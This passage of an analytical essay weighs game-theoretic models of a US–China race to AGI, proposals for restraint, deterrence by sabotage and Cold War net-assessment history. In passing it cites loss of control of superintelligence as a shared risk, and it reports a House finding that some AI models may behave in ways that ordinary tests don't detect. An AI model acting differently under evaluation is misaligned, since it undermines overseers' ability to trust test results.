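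| None | 10 | 3 | 0 | −10 | Always race |
| 10% if one races, 15% if both do | −1 | 3 | −15 | −19 | Match the rival |
| 10% if one races, 20% if both do | −1 | 3 | −20 | −19 | Always hold back |

With these payoffs, racing while the rival holds back isn't worthwhile if it carries more than about a 6.4% chance of catastrophe. If the rival is already racing, a country faces a 10% risk from that whatever it does, so it should hold back only if its own racing would push the total above 19%.

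An analyst who compares only the two countries' chances of winning will always conclude that they are playing the first game, even if they are playing one of the others. If they are in the second game and both governments take the analyst's advice, both race and each can expect −15, when 3 was available. The same happens if only one government is misinformed, because once it races, the other's best reply is to race too, however well it understands the danger. In the third game, the better-informed government holds back when the other races, and does worse (−19) than the one that ignored the risk (−1).

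Fear of defeat also matters. If officials score a catastrophe at −20, only twice as bad as losing, all three games become prisoner's dilemmas.

### When does restraint hold?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the choice to a single inequality. In its model, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

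A country that accelerates when its rival doesn't therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than the shared cost, c, and in a coordination game if it is less. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the slower country has a 30% chance of being first, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so joint restraint becomes stable once the shared cost exceeds 1.6. A smaller cost would be enough if the country in second place could soon put the technology to good use, since B would then be closer to A.

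Restraint is never the best reply to a racing rival in this model, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation. The third game in the worked example, by contrast, is possible only because the second racer adds to the danger.

They then let AGI take many rounds to arrive, with a chance p in each round that it doesn't. Meanwhile the countries earn something from ordinary progress: C each if neither accelerates, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each sets its pace once and keeps to it, joint restraint is stable when

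((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Suppose the second bracket, the temptation to accelerate, equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by at least 0.11. If it has a 50% chance, C must exceed F by at least 1, nine times as much. Cooperation is therefore much harder between governments that think AGI is near. Even the 0.11 margin is hard to meet, because a country that hurries would normally expect to earn more in the meantime, unless accidents or a public backlash set it back.

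Countries are more likely to cooperate if they can respond to each other's actions. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does, and this threat can sustain restraint when AGI is probably far off and both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing. But the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

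*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be for pausing to serve a state's own interest. In its model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched countries, both fairly sure how to build superintelligence, will race for a winner-take-all prize if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each will pause whatever the other does. In between, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.

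If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so an official who doubts that the winner takes everything needs much less fear of losing control to favor a pause.

However, the model's assumptions favor restraint. A country that pauses can still win later, and if it does, its superintelligence carries no risk, which few researchers would promise. When one country is well ahead, the model also has a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. That is a problem for anyone who hopes a leading country can use its lead to work on safety.

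### Can an accurate comparison add to the danger?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing where one stands in a race can make the race more dangerous. Net assessment is meant to give governments this knowledge.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

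A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by 0.3. At full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more cautious, the other team would gain by cutting precautions to overtake it. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 without giving the other team a reason to do this, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

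Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
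| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own skill or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows its rival is close has a reason to drop precautions.

This looks bad for net assessment, but governments can't really stay totally ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to total ignorance in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Governments can now study each other's models, so the practical question is whether knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own lowers the chance of disaster. The effect varies across the table. The extra knowledge cuts the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% in the second row but raises it in the last two.

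In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the side with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, which gives the weaker side some chance. They call a race decisive if a small lead is likely to settle it. A performance lead of 0.2 might give the leader a 55% chance of winning in a race of low decisiveness and a 98% chance in a highly decisive one.

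Emery-Xu and colleagues found that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically cut safety when they learn they are close. The calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead settles the outcome. An accurate comparison with a rival is therefore most dangerous in the kind of race that the race narrative describes, and should usually help when the race is less decisive.

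Wrong information can be worse than either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk. They also note that Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measures of its capabilities are often very inaccurate, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. The models leave this out, because their players always receive accurate information about each other. In practice, two countries could each believe they were slightly behind, which would give both a reason to cut corners.

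Governments that didn't know the size of the gap between them would also find some bargains harder to make. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind usually leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, but it cuts corners if the rivals are very hostile and the gap is small. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the country that is ahead shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A government could hardly judge whether to offer one without comparing itself with its rival.

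### Is racing against a state's own interest?

Some critics go further and argue that a well-informed, selfish state would not race to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show this from the racers' own premises. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

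On those premises, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the United States has no time for caution. The American lead disappears if China can steal the work, but China has more reason to use force if it can't.

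The same premises make losing control of the AI more likely. An advantage is decisive only if the leader's AI improves faster than anyone can copy it, and that speed leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which could threaten the democracy they meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state races only if it expects its rival to. Their example assigns payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in nine, so even poor verification would be enough. In the second game of the worked example, the threshold is 50%. The quality of verification needed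 therefore depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

They expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to check, because it would need huge data centres distinct from those used for ordinary civilian AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

A more basic difficulty is that a trust dilemma requires each state to prefer joint restraint to racing alone. The dangers make that preference plausible, but a government could still prefer to race alone if it was confident of controlling its system and doubted that its rival would dare to attack. The argument about power at home is also weaker for leaders than for citizens, since leaders might be the ones who gain the power.

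Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If the officials think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, they will build it. They would hold back only if they put the chance of China building it below 10%.

The argument also applies only to the race narrative. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and in 2024 they thought that such a lead was still the dominant aim in American politics.

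Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who later wrote with Rendall, reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* by questioning the payoffs. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind. In it, a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several separate catastrophes more likely. Making AI do what its designers intend would not stop a preventive war or keep AGI away from people who would misuse it. Those dangers call for laws, treaties and public debate, which take time. Racing also hurts technical research, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety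 research needs advanced systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it may, but they say that having such systems to study does little for the social problems.

They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could steal or sabotage the leading system before the lead grew. Racing alone is now worth the same as joint restraint, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

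Only the second change affects whether racing is the better choice. Lowering the value of a joint race makes that outcome worse, but racing is still the better reply whether the other government races or holds back. That changes only if racing alone no longer beats joint restraint, and it still would if it were worth 3.1 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but here the order depends on a small and uncertain adjustment. Their case would be stronger if they also lowered the value of racing alone to reflect the danger of catastrophe, since a lone racer can lose control too.

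They reply that no rival is certain to race, that a rival is less likely to race if the other state holds back, and that the world was not yet in a race to AGI in July 2025. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Whether their claims hold for China is a factual question that can't be settled with a payoff table.

They also consider whether states could threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. This might gain time, but they doubt it would work for long, because developers may eventually not need large data centres, which are easy targets. If cyberattacks stopped working, a state could threaten only missile strikes.

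### Do people race when they play the game?

People don't always choose the option with the best payoff in a payoff table, and role-playing games give some idea of what they do instead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024, in which participants played governments and technology companies.

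Races usually developed. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Theft of AI systems was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system, much as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Good endings almost always required cooperation, which was difficult and usually happened because governments imposed it.

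This fits the incentive account but doesn't rule out an effect of framing. The game's designers built it around race-like conditions and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the players had heard the situation described as a race before their first move. A better test would give some groups the same rules and resources without the language of a race.

### How much can words change?

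The words governments use can't change how far apart two countries really are in AI, or how hard it is to control a superintelligence. But most of the other inputs to these models are beliefs, such as how bad a rival's victory would be, how much the winner would gain, how soon AGI will arrive and whether the other side will hold back. Abraham and colleagues say that the competition between the United States and China depends fundamentally on how the two perceive the risks and rewards. So even if incentives drive governments to race, framing could still have a large effect by changing what governments believe those incentives are.

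Framing matters least where the real payoffs clearly favour one choice. In the first game of the worked example, two governments that spoke only of friendship would still have a reason to race. In the third, a government that understood the risk would hold back despite hostile speeches. Framing could make it race only by distorting its view of the payoffs.

In the second game, words can start a race without changing anyone's view of the technology. Suppose each government is 60% confident that the other will hold back. Restraint has an expected value of −5.8 and racing −6.6, so both hold back. If a belligerent speech cuts that confidence to 40%, the values become −10.2 for restraint and −9.4 for racing, so both race. Reassurance could have the opposite effect, though rivals have good reason to discount promises they can't check.

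Incentives can also shape what officials believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that its model treats each state as a single player, although politicians, parties and agencies pursue their own interests. A company that wants fewer rules benefits if officials believe that the race will be decided soon and that coming second would be a disaster. If the company persuades them, racing may be a rational choice for the government, even though the company promoted the belief to get fewer rules.

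## Can a competitive assessment favour restraint?

Defenders of net assessment argue that a government which compares itself carefully with its rival will sometimes find that it can safely slow down. A government that makes no comparison has to guess, and a frightened one will probably guess that it is behind. The formal models give this some support, since countries in one of them compete less once they learn they are far apart.

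Some of the method's admirers think an analyst should ask whether the two sides could avoid, limit or reshape the competition before asking how to win it. A competitive strategy is expensive and can provoke the rival, so they would reserve it for an opponent that refuses to settle and has lasting, predictable weaknesses. If the rival adapts quickly, a plan aimed at its present weaknesses soon goes out of date. That would be a reason not to base a thirty-year plan on China's current shortage of advanced chips.

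Marshall himself paid attention to at least one shared risk. He worried early about engineered diseases, wrote the foreword to a book on biosecurity in 2010, and commissioned several studies of threats from biotechnology.

### Finding room for restraint

An analyst would start by measuring the lead, which is difficult. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index concluded in the same month that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%.

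Both figures could be right, because one measures a difference in time and the other a difference in scores. If scores rise slowly, a rival may need eight months to gain the last few per cent. A government deciding how long it can delay a model needs the figure in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

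The analyst would then ask how fast the lead is shrinking. Until July 2026, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the United States led by six to 12 months. That month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (*China just erased America's AI lead*, Axios, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published by the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. An official who set policy by the latest estimate would have changed it twice in five months.

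Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, gives a range for the current gap between Chinese and US models and a separate estimate based on the long-run trend, because a sudden jump may not show up in a trend line.

How much a delay shrinks the lead also depends on how Chinese companies make progress. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its companies hold back new models for three months of testing. If Chinese companies make progress independently, the lead falls to four months. If half of their progress comes from copying American models, and the delay leaves them nothing new to copy, they advance only a month and a half, and the lead falls to five and a half months. The difference between the two cases would be smaller in practice, because Chinese companies could keep copying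 models already on the market.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If so, a delay would shorten the United States' lead by less than the length of the delay, and better protection against copying would reduce the loss further.

Some Chinese advances should worry Washington more than others. Kimi K3's coding results caused the alarm in July, but a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the model well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented Kimi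 K3's release, ten weeks after his remark, as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. The joint test suggests that the American lead had shrunk less in cyberattacks than in coding.

The two countries' different strengths help the case for restraint. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts the American advantage in computing power and top models with China's openness, low prices and fast-growing adoption. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, finishing the next American frontier model three months sooner won't win those customers back. Skipping tests to save those three months would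 then add danger for very little advantage.

Finally, the analyst would look for limits that would hurt the United States and China about equally. A cap on the largest training runs would hurt the United States more because it has more computing power, while a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would hurt China more because its strategy depends heavily on open release. The two governments might accept both limits together even if they would not agree to either one alone. Some such agreement may be necessary. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months since January 2026, so if an American company restricts a dangerous ability, a model without the restriction could be free to download soon afterwards.

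A government that looks for limits in this way can easily spoil its own negotiations. If it proposes only limits that favour itself, the other side will notice, and neither will get an agreement.

Limits also have to be checkable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to see each country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running on separate hardware. This would reduce suspicion, but both sides could still develop AI as fast as they liked.

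### Saving a lead to spend on safety

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead in AI can give up some of its lead for safety when the danger is greatest. It might delay for six months while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, or move much of its computing power from building stronger systems to making them safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin.

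Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything. He therefore recommends that the United States move fast now and offer China a deal only once an American victory is certain. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

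By his own standard, the time for restraint has not come and may never. The American lead has averaged seven months, so the United States would have to gain another 17, either by developing AI faster or by slowing China down. Some of his advice is useful whether or not it gains them. He wants AI companies to guard their research much better against theft, which would protect the lead without sacrificing any safeguard.

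A government with a two-year lead might still refuse to give any of it up. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of mere months could be decisive, so an official asked to give up six months can always reply that those months may be the decisive ones. He also doesn't say how large a lead must be before a government should stop extending it. Reporting quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that President Biden's senior advisers saw staying ahead of China as the purpose of every move, and advisers with that view have little reason to give up any of the lead.

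A national lead also may not give any one company time for a long delay. An American company may be seven months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of an American competitor. Miles Brundage gives some evidence of this pressure in an essay for Perry World House. He reports that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Only a government could make them all wait, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the government doing so when it is most afraid of losing.

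China might also attack before any deal is reached, as Rendall and colleagues argue, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be tremendous. The United States would be promising non-interference just after gaining the power to break that promise. Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept because it would have no alternative, but that is true only if the American advantage is overwhelming and permanent. If China could still catch up, the United States might have to enforce its safety rules by threatening war.

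### Making second place survivable

Other proposals try to reduce what a country loses by coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race to AGI, driven by the belief that the first state there will gain an enduring advantage, is itself a danger to the United States. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that their plan aims neither to win the race nor to restrict the pace of progress.

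Their strategy could still make restraint easier to choose. In the earlier example with invented numbers, restraint had the lower expected loss when the loss from finishing second was below about 32. If better defences cut that loss from 50 to 20, an official who had favoured racing should switch to restraint, even if his view of AI's dangers hasn't changed.

The answer depends on whether any defence would be good enough. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its weapons. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war.

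The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in the Perry World House collection. An attacker would have to carry out an extremely complicated strike without ever testing it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The Gulf War is weak evidence against this because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The coalition would have won easily after destroying 95% of Iraq's tanks, but if 5% of China's nuclear warheads survived a strike, the attacker could still lose several cities. Fearon seems more convincing about any AI that people can now describe in detail, though nobody can say much about the limits of a superintelligence.

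Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the Rideout strategy, adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders think an American system is about to neutralise their deterrent, they may attack even if the system could never have worked. Rideout's defences would therefore have to be convincing as well as effective. They could also cause alarm, since a weapon that counters Chinese drones may look to Beijing like preparation for an attack.

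In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, another RAND analyst, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, make its society resilient to AI-assisted attacks and accidents. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

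He expects superintelligence to emerge through perhaps a thousand small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. Progress in biology, for instance, would still have to wait for experiments and manufacturing. No single step would then put one country in control, and neither rival would have a clear reason to attack.

Mazarr uses "restraint" mainly to mean not attacking others or using AI to subjugate them. Both countries would keep developing AI. He does want them to coordinate on risks they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and this coordination would count as restraint on AI itself. But his plan could also lead to racing, because a government that must never fall decisively behind, and can't be sure how far behind it is, always has a reason to hurry.

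*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes safety part of the competition. It treats AI accidents as normal events and argues that even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound into a decisive one. Suppose AI would add 5% a year to the output of two countries that start out equal, but accidents cut that to 4% in one and 3% in the other. After 20 years, the first country's output would be about 21% higher than the second's.

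Jackson's argument supports stricter risk management now, and it doesn't depend on a treaty or on trusting China. It won't persuade someone who thinks AGI will settle the contest within three years, because the advantage takes 20 years to build up.

### More than one race

Other analysts accept the rivalry but say it has no single finish line. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. In four of them, countries compete to invent the best AI, to use it in defence and intelligence, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid.

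Kahl and Mitre think the United States has at most a narrow lead in inventing the best AI and a weaker position elsewhere. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers cheap systems to developing countries that American investors neglect. As advanced models become easier to obtain, developing them first may not be decisive, and the advantage may go to whoever uses them best.

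RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly argues that national security circles are training for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a marathon to spread AI through the economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from the history of Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States that nations gain more lasting power by spreading new technologies widely than by inventing them. He discusses what this means for AI in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?*

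If these writers are right, governments lose one of their best excuses for skipping tests. Kahl and Mitre also make direct recommendations for restraint, including simulating AI disasters to improve readiness and exchanging information with China about accidents and safety practices.

Most of their advice, however, is about going faster. A government that stops believing in one race may enter four others, and rushing an unreliable model into a power grid or an army could be as dangerous as rushing its development. Hospitals and generals offer some protection because they are slow to adopt tools they don't trust, which gives a country that wants AI to spread a reason to make it reliable. Believers in the race narrative can also object that the first country to build AGI would have millions of tireless workers to help spread it, and so would lead in adoption too. Ding's historical cases can't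 rule that out, since no earlier technology could do much of the work of its own adoption.

### Restraint under threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival states force restraint on each other. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists the strategy's three parts as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, which the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start by secretly spoiling its training runs and end by attacking its data centres.

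In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend restraint now, but only at one dangerous threshold. They set it at AI research that AI systems carry out with full autonomy, because this could produce both a runaway lead and a loss of control. Below that threshold, states would keep competing, and the strategy calls for them to secure their own supplies of chips and drones.

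Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war by mistake. The threat may not deter either, because a country that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged.

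Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will spy on rival projects and prepare to sabotage them whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to agree on warnings, limits and inspections first. They add that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and might switch to safer development methods to avoid provoking an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that their proposal doesn't create the danger of sabotage. Whether it reduces that danger depends on how well each side can see what the other is doing. Testers with full access to published Chinese models still disagree about whether those models are eight months behind or almost level. Intelligence agencies would have to judge a secret project from outside, and their judgement could decide whether there is a war. The inspections Hendrycks and Khoja propose would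 help a great deal, but governments that could agree on them might be able to agree on limits without threats of sabotage.

Deterrence also conflicts with the plans for resilience, so the United States could hardly follow both at once. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want to make AI facilities harder to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival would see this as a drastic escalation, because a state that could no longer be stopped might be preparing to seize control.

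### Speed for the sake of stability

Sarah Kreps argues for faster development rather than restraint. Her worry about the ambiguous years before AGI assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that governments and companies can roughly judge each other's progress from published test results and the amount of computing power used. She states both assumptions in the Perry World House collection.

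Kreps also thinks AGI would help prevent wars once it arrived. It could predict how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and rivals that used similar simulations might expect similar results. They would then be less likely to misread each other in a crisis.

Much of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, which doesn't require speed. Two governments could publish test results and track each other's data centres while developing AI slowly. Speed might even make openness less likely, because a country in a close race has more to hide. Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress and its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy.

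Her timetable matters too, because if AGI is 20 years away, halving the wait would remove a decade of uncertainty. In the same collection, Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of that uncertain period is left to cut, and hurrying would mostly reduce the time for making the systems safe.

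### From findings to recommendations

The House joint report of November 2026 shows how a competitive assessment can contain reasons for restraint without recommending it. It finds that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models and that Chinese models succeed largely because they are cheap and adaptable. Neither finding gives the United States a reason to rush its own frontier models. The report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, a problem that American models share.

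The House Homeland Security Committee and its partners produced a competitive strategy that does not call for a race. Its recommendations fall under five headings: build an American alternative, find out which models are running, share information about threats, make illicit copying costly, and set lasting rules with allies. The headings include no proposal to slow American development, agree limits with China, or drop safeguards, and tracking which models are in use is itself a safeguard.

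They set out to investigate Chinese models in the American economy, so it is not surprising that they didn't ask how much delay the United States could accept. To answer that, a government has to know what it wants a lead for. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, found that relatively little attention was going to a comprehensive American strategy, even after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In 1972, Marshall had told the Air Force to clarify the nation's goals as well as study its rival. Without clear goals, an analyst can report that the United States is seven months ahead but can't say whether a three-month delay would be acceptable.

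## What did Cold War governments do with competitive assessments?

American officials compared their own forces with the Soviet Union's for more than 40 years. Many of their estimates are now public, as are some of the Soviet records needed to check them. No such record exists for AI. Four Cold War episodes are documented well enough to examine what the analysts said, who read it, what the government did next and whether the analysts were right.

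Only one of the four, the Office of Net Assessment's work on Soviet air defences and spending, was net assessment in Marshall's sense. The others mostly involved outside panels or intelligence estimates, and the estimates described Soviet forces without systematically comparing them with American ones. Critics who cite the missile gap as evidence against net assessment are therefore citing a failure of less systematic work. This is only a limited defence of net assessment, because a president or senator reading an alarming document had little reason to care which kind it was.

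### The missile gap

In 1957 the White House asked a panel of outside experts about protecting civilians from nuclear attack. H. Rowan Gaither led the panel until he fell ill, and it had more than ninety participants, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on its work. The panel ended up comparing the whole military effort of the United States with that of the Soviet Union. Its report reached President Eisenhower in November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Congress later published the report as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

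The panel expected the Soviet Union to have a significant force of intercontinental missiles by 1959, when American bombers would be almost defenceless against them. It wanted the United States to increase its planned force of these missiles from 80 to 600 and build fallout shelters across the country. The full programme would have cost $44 billion over five years, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year.

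Some of the panel's advice was sound. American bombers weren't ready to take off at short notice, and the panel wanted perhaps 500 of them able to leave before an attack arrived. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was already moving in that direction. It later went further to fix this weakness by keeping some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, but that created a new risk of accidents. The flights continued until crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium.

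The panel also saw a shared risk. It predicted that by the 1970s each side might be able to nearly annihilate the other, and concluded that the two governments should keep trying to reach a dependable arms agreement. Readers seem to have missed this conclusion. Even the foreword that the Joint Committee on Defense Production added in 1976 says the panel neglected arms control.

Eisenhower accepted little of the programme. Defence spending rose slightly, and he ordered further studies. A little more than a month after Eisenhower received the report, the journalist Chalmers Roberts described it on the front page of the Washington Post. *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* gives the headline as "Secret report sees U.S. in grave peril". The headline did not mention the panel's admission that it had too few solid facts about Soviet capabilities.

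Intelligence analysts were meanwhile trying to count missiles they couldn't see. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a CIA history that sets the forecasts of an estimate from February 1960 beside the numbers that later analysis established:

| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force's forecast | Intelligence community's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
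| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Soviet leaders had found their first missile model too cumbersome and were waiting for a better one. The analysts could detect Soviet missile tests and wrongly, but reasonably, assumed that a country that kept testing a missile meant to deploy it.

Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not photographed most of the Soviet Union. That was true, and it meant that failing to find more sites could not change the Air Force's mind.

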